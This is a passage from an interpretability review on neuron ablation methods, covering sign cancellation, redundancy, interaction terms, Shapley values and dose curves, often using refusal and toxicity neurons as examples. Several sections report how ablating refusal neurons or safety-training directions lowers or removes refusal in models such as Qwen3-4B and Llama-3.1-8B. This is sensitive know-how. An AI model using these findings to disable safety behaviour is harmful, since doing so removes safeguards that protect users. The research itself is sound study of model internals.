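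The collapse is also weak evidence that the pruned neurons were specific to place names, because losing half its neurons would impair a model on most tasks. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, removing the same number of random neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, which Lo and colleagues note was a larger drop than removing the concept neurons caused.

Relearning is easily mistaken for redundancy when a researcher ablates neurons and then trains the model further before measuring the behaviour, because the ablation will seem to have failed. Measuring the behaviour before any further training avoids this mistake.

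## Whether a group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects

If ablating a group of neurons has no effect, a researcher can ablate the same neurons one at a time. If the neurons cancel one another, some single ablations lower the behaviour measure, others raise it, and the effects add up to the group's null result. If other neurons compensate for their loss, each single ablation does little. The behaviour measure drops only when the researcher ablates the compensating neurons as well, and the drop is larger than the sum of the drops from single ablations.

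Let Δ(S) be the loss from ablating a set of units S, meaning the intact value of the measured quantity minus its value after the ablation. A negative loss is a gain. The interaction between units i and j is

I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a group's effect equals the sum of its members' single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A group of twelve neurons has 4,083 such terms. The interaction between two members is zero when each contribution stays fixed whatever else the researcher removes, as in pure sign cancellation. It is positive for a unit and its backup, and larger subsets can interact too.

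A group's effect can equal the sum of its members' effects under redundancy as well as under cancellation. If all the backups are outside the ablated group, the single losses and the group's loss are all zero. To tell the two apart, one has to look at the single effects, because cancellation requires some of them to be losses and others gains.

### Two meanings of "redundancy"

The table gives five invented pairs of units. The measured quantity is the projection, and only the two units in each pair contribute to it. The last column divides the size of the joint loss by the sum of the sizes of the single losses.

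| Pair | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each contribute +5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A contributes +5 and B −5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A contributes +10, and B does so only when A is off | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 10/0 |
| A only activates B, which contributes +10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| A contributes +10, and B subtracts 60 percent of that | 4 | −6 | 4 | +6 | 0.4 |

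Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for redundancy in a small digit classifier by checking whether removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the two single removals. Redundancy here means a positive interaction. Other authors use the word when the joint effect is smaller than the sum. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, applied it to a model of gene activity in which ablating two related features together had about 0.74 times the summed effects of ablating each alone, and ablating three had 0.59 times the corresponding sum.

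A ratio below 1 can occur even when no unit is spare. In the table, the ratio is below 1 when A and B cancel, when A works only through B, and when B suppresses A. In each of these pairs, removing either unit changes the projection. The backup pair has a spare unit, but its ratio is undefined because both single losses are zero.

The second usage does suit experiments that restore units instead of removing them. The backup pair works like the OR gate described earlier, so switching on either unit restores 10, and switching on both also restores 10, although the single gains sum to 20. Redundant units therefore have a joint effect larger than the sum of their single effects under ablation and smaller than that sum under restoration. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), searches that corrupt activations can't recover complete OR gates, and searches that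 restore them can't recover complete AND gates, in which both units are needed.

GPT-2 small has an OR gate among the attention heads that complete a sentence with the right person's name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main heads that copy the name, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the score margin between the right name and the wrong one changed by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Ablating those three heads together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven single ablations. Sign cancellation can't produce that excess if each head's contribution is fixed.

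A positive interaction can also arise when a suppressor responds to a promoter. In the last pair of the table, B has less to subtract once A is gone, so the interaction is positive although neither unit is a backup. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) compared such interactions on the same name-completion task. Removing the main heads lowered the margin by 0.304, and removing the heads that oppose the right name raised it by 2.270. If these effects were independent, removing both groups would have raised the margin by 1.966. Per pair of heads, the main heads' interaction with the opposing heads was 6.8 times as large as their interaction with the backups under mean ablation, and 5.3 times as large under zero ablation. Opposing units in a trained network may therefore fail the additivity test that pure cancellation passes. Single ablations still distinguish them from backups, because removing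 a suppressor raises the measure and removing a backup does not.

### Contributions that add while the behaviour does not

The behaviour measure can show an interaction even when the units don't influence one another. In Model R, removing any one neuron doesn't change the behaviour, but removing all fourteen lowers it by 10, although each removal lowers the projection by exactly 1. The ceiling in the readout creates the whole difference between the group's effect and the sum of the single effects. The same ceiling creates an interaction of the opposite sign in Model C. Removing the +6 neuron lowers y by 6, removing the −6 neuron leaves y at its ceiling, and removing both changes nothing, so the interaction is −6 when measured on y, though it is zero when measured on the projection.

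Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a general formula for the interaction between a single patched component and the rest of the residual stream. The interaction depends on how far each of them moves and on how curved the map from the stream to the output is. If the map is affine (a linear function plus a constant), the interaction is zero. A ceiling or a threshold makes the map nonlinear, so the interaction can be nonzero. The formula also implies that weak interventions look additive in almost any model, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, the interactions were practically zero, so a method that assumes additivity could do well on such models and fail on a trained one.

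Counting correct answers imposes an especially sharp threshold, since an answer changes only when its margin changes sign. Liu and colleagues ablated two neurons in Qwen3.5-2B that make the model correct a user's false claims. Ablating one neuron changed the outcome on one prompt, ablating the other changed it on two, and ablating both changed it on five. They call the circuit cooperative, but the neurons' contributions to the margin may still have added exactly. If a prompt has a margin of 3 and each neuron contributes 2, removing either one leaves a margin of 1 and the same answer, while removing both leaves a margin of -1 and reverses the answer.

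Meyes and colleagues' digit classifier has the same ambiguity, but spare units are a poor explanation for one of its results. Removing two units together improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.16 percentage points, more than the sum of the improvements from removing each alone (3.14 and 0.45 points). Losing a unit and its backup should not improve a network's performance. Both units were in the same layer, so neither could have responded to the other's removal. The excess must have come from the later layer or from measuring performance by counting correct digits.

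Testing the projection as well as the behaviour removes much of this ambiguity. An interaction in the behaviour but not in the projection suggests that the readout causes it, provided that the behaviour depends on this direction. An interaction in both means that some unit responded to the removal of another. The researcher has to read the projection late enough for such a response to occur. Neurons in one layer all compute their activations from the same input, so their losses on the projection read directly after that layer add up exactly in every model. Finding additivity there is therefore uninformative.

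The two measures can differ considerably. In the refusal experiments on Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues measured both the linear projection onto their refusal direction and the score gap between refusing and complying tokens. When they raised the number of ablated neurons from 200 to 1,000, the drop in the projection grew from 56.9 to 66.1. The drop in the score gap grew from 56 percent to 120 percent, so the gap changed sign.

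### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of neurons in groups of twelve, a size small enough to make this possible. The work followed a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". That demonstration did not show how many of the 18 neurons the effect required. Yavuz did not test those neurons, but chose new groups in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

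The measure was the margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of one chosen wrong answer. All interventions acted at the last token of the prompt. In each group, six neurons had the largest measured individual effects, and the other six had the next largest effects according to a gradient-based estimate.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in ten questions about capitals. Zeroing all twelve neurons lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing twelve random neurons hardly changed it. Yavuz predicted the effect of every subset by adding the effects of its members. The predictions accounted for 99 percent of the variation among subsets, with a slope of 1.00, and no pair's interaction exceeded the threshold of 5 percent of the group's effect. The pattern held on ten more questions.

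These results are evidence against backups within the group, at least for this measure, but some members could still have opposing effects. If every neuron supported the right answer and the effects added exactly, two subsets with no neuron in common could not each supply more than half of the group's effect, because together they would exceed the whole. Yavuz found pairs of disjoint subsets at the 50 percent threshold for eight of the ten questions. Either some of the twelve neurons worked against the right answer, or small departures from additivity put the pairs just over the threshold. The signs of the neurons' individual effects would distinguish these explanations.

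The group also carried no information specific to individual questions. Replacing the twelve activations with their values from other capital questions left the margin unchanged. The activations typically differed by 0.12 from their average on the other questions, while their typical size was 2.53. The margin depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and zeroing them removed it. The effects of neurons in a group can therefore be additive even when the group has no part in representing the concept under study.

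The second study used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer, which Yavuz calls the bridge, is Simba. He copied the activations of twelve neurons from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question. The answer counted as flipped if the bridge then scored higher than the right answer. Copying activations from random neurons never flipped the answer.

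| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Median of these smallest subsets | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Variation explained by adding single effects | 90% | 89% | 84% |
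| Slope of the additive fit | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs that interact beyond the threshold | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

A subset is minimal if it flips the answer and no smaller part of it does. In seventeen cases, two minimal subsets with no neurons in common each flipped the answer. This happened more often when the answer was already close to flipping. Of the answers that the full group flipped, 13 of the 15 with an original margin below 4 had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and treats the comparison as exploratory. Disjoint flipping subsets can resemble redundancy even when effects are purely additive, because many combinations of those effects can reach the threshold when the margin is small.

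However, additive effects of one sign do not explain every case. If all effects were additive and had the same sign, two disjoint subsets that each overcame the whole margin would give the full group an effect of at least twice the margin. On the seven questions that all three models could answer, the full group's median effect was 1.83 times the margin in Llama and 1.80 times in Gemma, so at most three questions in either model can have exceeded 2. Yet four questions in Llama and five in Gemma had disjoint flipping subsets. Where a question had such subsets but the full group's effect was less than twice the margin, either the two subsets partly duplicated each other's effect or some other member of the group had an effect of the opposite sign.

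The slopes below 1 favour duplication, because subsets had less effect on average than the sum of their members' effects. Redundancy predicts this when an experiment copies in a new answer. But patching also disrupted the old answer. The margin still fell by 85 to 92 percent when Yavuz copied activations from an unrelated question, so the experiment mixes the effect of adding the new answer with that of removing the old one. A readout that levels off would also lower the slope. Rounding may also have contributed, since Yavuz ran this study at a lower numerical precision than the first one, and errors in the single effects flatten a fitted slope.

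The small number of interacting pairs is consistent with the low slopes, because a scan of pairs can miss a deviation that is plain in the group as a whole. A group of twelve has 66 pairs. If the group's effect fell one fifth short of the sum of its members' effects, and the shortfall were spread evenly over the pairs, each pair would account for about 0.3 percent of that sum, far below the threshold.

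In the four cases where patching all twelve neurons did not flip the answer, patching any of the smaller subsets did not flip it either. If suppressors had cancelled the effect of strong promoters, patching the promoters alone should have flipped the answer, so strong cancellation within the groups seems unlikely in these cases.

The ranking of the subsets was almost the same for other phrasings of the same question, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On different questions, the same neurons moved the answer by only 9 to 18 percent of the margin, compared with 152 to 189 percent on their own question. A group's effect can therefore be additive and stable under rephrasing but still specific to one question, which fits poorly with a general concept direction.

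The main limitation for the redundancy debate is that Yavuz chose neurons mostly for their individual effects, so a backup with no effect in the intact model was unlikely to enter a group. Gong and colleagues prove that an inactive backup and an irrelevant unit can be identical in activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, in which case no ranking based on these three quantities can distinguish them. Near-additivity within a group chosen this way is therefore weak evidence about backups outside it. Yavuz also measured score margins but not projections, so the readout could be the source of every deviation from additivity he found.

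### Refusal neurons whose effects nearly add

Liu and colleagues tested additivity because Perturbation Probing depends on it. If a neuron's effect changed with the state of the other neurons, a ranking of single neurons would be unreliable. They took the fifteen highest-ranked neurons in each of four models, ablated all 105 pairs, and computed the violation

ε = |ΔF({i,j}) − ΔF({i}) − ΔF({j})| / |ΔF({i,j})|

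where F is the refusal score. In Qwen3-4B, the mean violation was 0.022 ± 0.018, so the single effects predicted the joint effect to within about 2 percent.

One argument is that the effects of neurons in the same layer must add exactly, since ablating one doesn't change the input of the others. Results in Llama-3.1-8B partly fit this argument. The mean violation of additivity was 0.064 for pairs within a layer and 0.259 for pairs in different layers. Later computation, including the final normalisation, keeps the within-layer violation from being zero.

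Liu and colleagues note that the test is informative only if the single effects rise above the measurement noise. In Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, the average single effects were 0.028 and 0.069, and the violations were between 0.74 and 1.48, which they attribute to noise. They accept that the test can't rule out interactions in distributed circuits, where each neuron's effect is below the noise, and these are the circuits that researchers usually claim are redundant.

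The restriction to measurable effects is stricter for Qwen3-4B, where the figure of 0.022 covers only pairs in which at least one neuron changed F by more than 0.5 on its own. This filter would exclude a pair of perfect backups, which has two single effects of zero and a violation of 1. Pairs that cancel are also a problem for this measure, because their joint effect, the denominator of ε, is close to zero. The low violation shows that influential refusal neurons act almost independently in this model, but it does not show whether weaker ones replace each other.

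The predictions for whole groups, which the previous section used to look for self-repair, also provide a test of additivity. In Qwen3-4B, the sum of the neurons' individual contributions predicted the drop in the projection with an error of 3.7 percent for 50 neurons and 8.6 percent for 1,000. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured drop exceeded the predicted one at every group size, by up to 37 percent.

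The prediction sums what each neuron writes directly, c_n·a_n, not the losses from single ablations, so the 37 percent excess does not by itself show that neurons back each other up. For the backup pair in the table, the direct contributions are 10 and 0, and removing both units lowers the projection by 10, exactly as predicted.

The excess in Llama more likely arose because the ablated neurons also drove later components that write along the refusal direction. Removing a neuron then removes its own contribution and part of theirs. This can happen with a single neuron, so the excess need not involve any interaction between the ablated neurons. Liu and colleagues checked 184 pairs among the top thirty neurons in this model. They added up the pair interactions on each prompt, and the totals had a correlation of only 0.20 with what the single-neuron terms left unexplained. Ablating 1,000 neurons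 also degraded about half of the model's outputs, so the largest ratio comes from a model that no longer worked normally.

Comparing all three quantities would distinguish these possibilities. The sum of the contributions is what the group writes in the intact model. The sum of the single-ablation losses also includes how later components respond to each removal, and the group-ablation loss includes how they respond to removing all the members at once. If the single-ablation losses add up to much less than the contributions, but the group-ablation loss matches the sum of the contributions, the group contains backups for its own members.

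### When there are too many subsets to test

Testing every subset of n neurons takes 2ⁿ ablations per prompt. That is 4,096 ablations for twelve neurons, about a million for twenty, and about 10¹⁵ for the fifty neurons of a typical group ablation. Testing only the pairs among fifty neurons takes 1,225 ablations but misses interactions among three or more.

Conditioning on a known set takes far fewer measurements. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of each candidate unit twice, once in the intact model and once with the known set removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. The change in effect equals the sum of all interactions, of every order, between the candidate and the removed set, so researchers need not measure each interaction separately. For the name-completion heads, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with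 67 percent for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much the model's performance drops.

For a group without a known core, researchers can sample subsets using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. If v(S) is the measured quantity when the units in S are on and the rest of the n units are off, the Shapley value of unit i is

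φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average change from switching on unit i when the units come on in random order. An exact calculation needs all the subsets, as *TokenShapley* (2025) notes for the same formula applied to data points. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) instead estimates the values for neural units from a sample of orderings. With 200 orderings of fifty neurons, this takes about 10,000 ablations per prompt.

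Shapley values always add up to the effect of the whole group, so the fact that they do is not a test of additivity. They also hide the arrangement of the units, as the five pairs show:

| Pair | Single losses of A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B each contribute +5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| A contributes +5 and B −5 | 5 and −5 | 5 and −5 |
| B is a backup for A | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
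| A works only through B | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| B subtracts 60 percent of what A writes | 4 and −6 | 7 and −3 |

Three of the pairs have the same Shapley values, partly because neurons with equal contributions in every context must receive equal values. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) lists this rule among the method's axioms. Comparing each Shapley value with the single loss is more useful. If there are no interactions, a unit's Shapley value equals its isolated effect, as *All for 1-Bit* (2026) points out for whole layers. A Shapley value well above the single loss suggests a backup, provided the single loss is not negative, and a value well below it suggests that the unit works only together with others. Fixed contributions that cancel keep their opposite signs in both columns.

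A researcher can also fit an additive model to some of the sampled subsets and check its predictions on the rest, much as *Mechanistic Tomography* did for groups of heads. A few hundred random subsets may be enough to estimate the fit and slope that Yavuz obtained from all 4,096. Sampling is a poor substitute for his search for minimal and disjoint sets, because a small sufficient subset could exist even if the sample contains none.

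## Ablating each sign separately and in growing numbers

To test whether sign cancellation caused a null result, a researcher can ablate the promoters alone, the suppressors alone, and both groups together. These three ablations are enough, without sampling subsets. Repeating this sign-separated ablation with increasing numbers of neurons gives a dose curve for each sign.

### The procedure and its predictions

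1. Choose a concept direction v and a set of prompts on which the concept is present. For each neuron, compute the amount that the ablation will take out of the projection, c_i(a_i − r_i), and average it over the prompts. For zero ablation, this is the contribution c_i·a_i.
2. Put the neurons with a positive average in one group and those with a negative average in another. Set aside neurons whose sign often changes between prompts.
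3. Rank the neurons within each group by size.
4. On new prompts, ablate the top k promoters, then the top k suppressors, then both. Repeat with a larger k.
5. In every run, record the behaviour measure and the projection, both right after the ablated layers and near the end of the model.

In Models R and C, with k = 2, the procedure gives these values of the projection s and the behaviour y:

| Neurons removed | R: s | R: y | C: s | C: y |
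|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two largest promoters | 12 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Two largest suppressors | R has none | R has none | 21 | 10 |
| Both groups | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In C, ablating each sign separately shifts the projection by 11 in opposite directions, and the two shifts cancel when both signs are ablated together. In R, removing promoters lowers the projection, but the behaviour persists until the fifth promoter is removed.

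On the prompts used to sort the neurons, removing those with positive contributions necessarily lowers the projection, and removing those with negative contributions raises it, because the projection is a sum of these terms. These opposite movements support cancellation as the explanation for a null result only if they are nearly equal in size and each is large enough to change the behaviour. The ablations must also be tested on new prompts, because a neuron whose contribution fluctuates around zero can land in either group by chance, and removing such neurons has no average effect on new prompts.

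A list of contributions can sometimes show that cancellation is unlikely. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) lists what the ten leading attention heads write along a refusal direction. Nine raise the projection, by between 0.139 and 0.742, and one lowers it by 0.130. Their cancellation ratio is about 1.1, so if ablating these ten heads had little effect, opposing signs among them would not be the reason. Other components could be the reason, since MLP blocks supply 38 percent of what the model writes along the direction.

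### Three signs that are easy to confuse

The sign of a neuron's contribution is the sign of its output weights relative to v (the sign of c_i) multiplied by the sign of its activation a_i.

| | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|
| c_i positive | Raises the projection | Lowers it |
| c_i negative | Lowers it | Raises it |

Only the sign of the product separates promoters from suppressors. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* sorted neurons into these four cells by their alignment with a toxicity probe and their average activation before preference training. Among the neurons whose projection onto the probe fell during training, about half had negative activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, as did 90 percent in GPT-2 Medium. Sorting by output weights alone would have put the neurons with negative activations in the wrong group. In GPT-2 Medium, there would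 be tens of thousands of these errors, though each would be small because GELU never returns a large negative number.

A neuron's sign is also defined relative to a single direction. When the same study described toxicity in GPT-2 Medium with three directions instead of one, most neurons aligned inconsistently with them. A neuron could point toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so neurons could no longer be sorted consistently into the four groups.

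Some studies define a contribution by its total effect on the output, including its effect through later layers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) does this for an image classifier whose activations are never negative, and finds contributions of both signs. In the classifier's early layers, a channel's positive and negative contributions were strongly correlated in size, so labeling the whole channel positive or negative would hide much of what it does. The correlation weakened in later layers.

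In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) separated neurons' values by another sign, that of the input to the activation function, which is w_gate·x in a gated neuron. When this input is negative, Swish returns a small negative number, never below about −0.28, and many analyses treat the neuron as inactive. Kong and colleagues replaced every negative gate input with zero in about 1 percent of the neurons in each layer. Since Swish(0) is 0, this zero-ablates each chosen neuron, but only at tokens where its gate input is negative.

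They chose the neurons whose gate inputs deviated most from a bell curve. For comparison, they applied the same change to random neurons, and to enough of the least unusual neurons to make the model's general predictions about equally bad. The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in a grammar test for which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability (chance is 50 percent).

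| Model | Intact | Selected 1 percent | Random 1 percent | 20 to 50 percent, equal general damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

In Llama and Mistral, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the rest of the network did not make up for the missing values. General damage cannot explain the fall, because ablating other neurons did as much general damage without lowering accuracy in either model. On eight tests of other abilities in Llama, ablating the larger set did more harm, raising the error rate by about 11 points on average, compared with about 4 for the selected neurons.

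The experiment does not show whether promoters and suppressors of grammatical forms cancel. A negative gate input fixes the sign of only one factor in the activation. The other factor, w_in·x, can have either sign, and so can c_i, so the removed values probably included pushes in both directions. The last column offers slight evidence of opposition. In Llama and Mistral, accuracy rose by 1.5 and 2.6 points when the larger set lost its negative inputs, and losing spare copies could not have caused that. Perhaps the removed values favoured the ungrammatical sentence on balance, or the ablation disrupted a misleading cue elsewhere.

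### Experiments that treated two sign groups separately

Liu and colleagues divided their fifty refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B by the sign of c_n. They describe the 22 neurons with a positive c_n as gatekeepers that promote refusal, and the 28 with a negative c_n as amplifiers that suppress compliance. But c_n alone does not determine whether a neuron promotes or suppresses refusal, so an amplifier may do either.

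Ablating both groups together had an effect within 12.6 percent of the sum of their separate effects. This makes it unlikely that one group is a backup for the other. It does not show whether the groups oppose each other, because the paper reports no figure for either group alone. Separate effects of −30 and −34 percent would add up to the 64 percent drop from ablating all fifty neurons, and so would −90 and +26 percent.

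The published scores I_n do not settle the question either, because they measure a change between two prompts rather than the contribution on the original prompt. Liu and colleagues needed c_n·a_n for every neuron to predict the effect of the group ablation, so summing the positive and negative terms separately would answer it without a new experiment.

An experiment in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* comes closer to testing each sign separately on one concept direction in a language model. The researchers took the neurons whose projection onto the toxicity probe fell during DPO and set them, one group after another, to their average activations after DPO. The table gives the toxicity scores.

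| Groups changed so far | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| c_i positive, activation positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| And c_i negative, activation negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| And c_i positive, activation negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| And c_i negative, activation positive | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
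| For comparison, full DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Training weakened the neurons in the first two groups, which promoted toxicity according to the sign of their contributions, and strengthened those in the last two, which suppressed it. Both kinds of change lowered toxicity in every model. When the researchers changed only the neurons that DPO had moved toward toxicity, toxicity rose in every model. The changes toward and away from toxicity therefore have opposite effects on behaviour, as sign cancellation requires.

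If the changes toward toxicity had offset part of DPO's effect, leaving them out should give a lower toxicity score than DPO. It did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral but not in Llama or Gemma, where patching the four groups reduced toxicity slightly less than DPO did. The comparison is imperfect because DPO also changed the attention blocks and the patch gave each neuron one fixed average value. The experiment also replaced activations instead of removing them, and the researchers measured toxicity on the same prompts they had used to sort the neurons. The experiment shows that training makes opposing changes along a concept direction, but it doesn't show that opposing contributions hide the effect of an ablation.

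Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, ablated two sign groups separately in an image model. They looked for channels that responded differently to two patches that have the same colour but look different to people. Setting all 140 such channels in one block to zero reduced the difference in a later block by 43.8 percent, while zeroing 140 random channels reduced it by 4.7 percent on average. Most of the reduction came from the channels that responded less to the first patch than to the second. Zeroing only the channels that responded more to the first patch had almost no effect.

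Ranka and Chopra call the more important group suppressors, but removing a suppressor should have increased the difference. They assign signs by how a channel responds, and a channel that responds less to the first patch can still increase the later difference if its output weights are negative. The result doesn't support cancellation between the groups, because one of them had almost no effect. It is also based on only 35 images, and the median reduction was 21.8 percent on images not used to select channels.

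### The shapes of dose curves

A dose curve can fall in proportion to the number of neurons removed, stay flat before it falls, or change direction.

A proportional fall suggests many contributions of similar size and the same sign, with no redundancy among them. If the largest contributors are removed first, the curve falls steeply and then levels off. Liu and colleagues found this shape for refusal in Qwen3-4B, on the same sixteen prompts they had used to find the neurons. The effect per neuron was largest with two neurons ablated, at 7.0 percent each, and the curve levelled off at around 37 neurons.

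Redundancy predicts a flat stretch followed by a fall, but other arrangements produce the same shape. Suppose a researcher removes Model C's neurons in order of absolute size and happens to take the suppressor first in each pair, so the order is −6, +6, −5, +5 and then the ten small promoters.

| Neurons removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection in R | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
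| Projection in C | 10 | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Behaviour in both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

R and C have identical behaviour curves at every dose, although R has spare neurons and C has none. If the researcher removes only promoters, R's behaviour holds until the fifth removal, while C's falls with the first.

Ablating the promoter first in each pair would take C's behaviour from 10 to 4, back to 10, down to 5 and back to 10. A researcher who tested only two, four and six neurons would miss these swings, so the size of the steps between tests matters too.

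Counts of outcomes can also stay flat while the underlying scores change. Liu and colleagues removed up to ten neurons from Qwen3.5-2B and counted how many of sixteen false claims the model corrected. The count fell from 14 to 13 with the first neuron and to 9 with the second, stayed at 9 through the fourth, then fell to 4 with the fifth and stayed there. They describe the drops as phase transitions, but the score margins behind the answers may have shrunk steadily throughout.

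In the toxicity table, Llama's four groups account for nearly equal shares of the reduction in projection, yet adding them one after another lowered the toxicity score by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. Cancellation probably doesn't explain why the first groups had so little effect, because every selected neuron had moved away from toxicity on average. A threshold in the behaviour or spare capacity among the toxic signals would explain it better.

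Redundancy does not predict that the effect of ablation will change direction as more neurons are removed. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons in Llama-3.2-3B by gradient times activation. Ablating the top ten widened the refusal gap by 15.1 percent, while ablating the top fifty narrowed it by 40.3 percent. Opposing contributions would produce such a reversal, but so could noise, general damage to the model, or a later component that responds differently once more neurons are gone.

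### Ten neurons with almost no effect, twenty with a large one

Liu and colleagues also measured a dose curve for refusal in Qwen3-4B on 200 prompts that they had not used to find the neurons.

| Neurons removed | Change in the refusal gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.8% | −3.3 to −0.2 |
| 20 | −39.7% | −43.0 to −36.3 |
| 50 | −56.6% | −60.4 to −52.8 |
| 100 | −64.3% | −68.5 to −60.1 |
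| 200 | −71.3% | −75.7 to −66.9 |

Ablating the first ten neurons lowered the gap by about 2 points, and ablating the next ten lowered it by another 38. The intervals are far apart, so sampling error does not plausibly explain the difference. Based on the ranking, the first ten should have had the larger effect, because their published scores add up to 10.0 in absolute value and those of the next ten to 3.9.

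Elsewhere in the study, ablating the top ten neurons in the same model lowered the gap by 56.2 percent. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two measurements may use different prompts, in which case the weak effect of the first ten neurons depends on the prompts. One of the figures may also be wrong.

Redundancy could produce the flat start if other components compensated for the loss of the first ten neurons but not of all twenty. However, the gap is a difference between token scores, so it has no obvious ceiling that could hide a loss. All twenty neurons are also in the last eight of 36 layers, so few later components could respond. If cancellation is the cause, the first ten should include promoters and suppressors of similar total strength on these prompts. Alternatively, the first ten may write little on the original prompts and rank high because they react strongly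 to garbled keywords.

Three more ablations on the same 200 prompts would distinguish between these explanations. The researchers would first compute c_n·a_n to identify the promoters and suppressors among the first ten neurons.

| Neurons removed | Sign cancellation | Redundancy | First ten write little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters among the first ten | Gap falls clearly | Little change | Little change |
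| Suppressors among the first ten | Gap rises clearly | Little change | Little change |
| Neurons 11 to 20 only | Falls by about 38 points | Falls by much less | Falls by about 38 points |

The first ten neurons are still active in the last run, so it helps test whether the two sets can replace each other. If they can, the first ten will compensate for the loss of the second set. If the sets act independently, removing the second set will have the same effect whether or not the first is active.

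### Refusal that returned when more directions were removed

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, also found a curve that reverses, but by removing directions instead of neurons. For 200 harmful prompts, Nakamura subtracted a base model's activations from those of its safety-trained version, using the same chat formatting for both. A singular value decomposition of the differences gave perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the difference each one accounts for. Nakamura then removed the first k directions from the activations in a band of middle layers and measured how often the model refused 100 other harmful prompts. With no directions removed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 97 percent of them.

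| Directions removed | Refusal rate | 95 percent interval | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.17 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.95 |

Removing the fourth and fifth directions seems to have restored refusals that removing the first three had prevented. The intervals at three and five directions overlap only between 0.85 and 0.87, but the rebound could still be chance. A standard test that treats the two runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01, which overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing the whole curve.

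Scoring errors could also explain part of it. Nakamura counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of fifteen key phrases, and reports that a language model judge gave the same label to all 150 responses it checked. Yet Nakamura describes seven of those responses as complying despite containing a refusal phrase.

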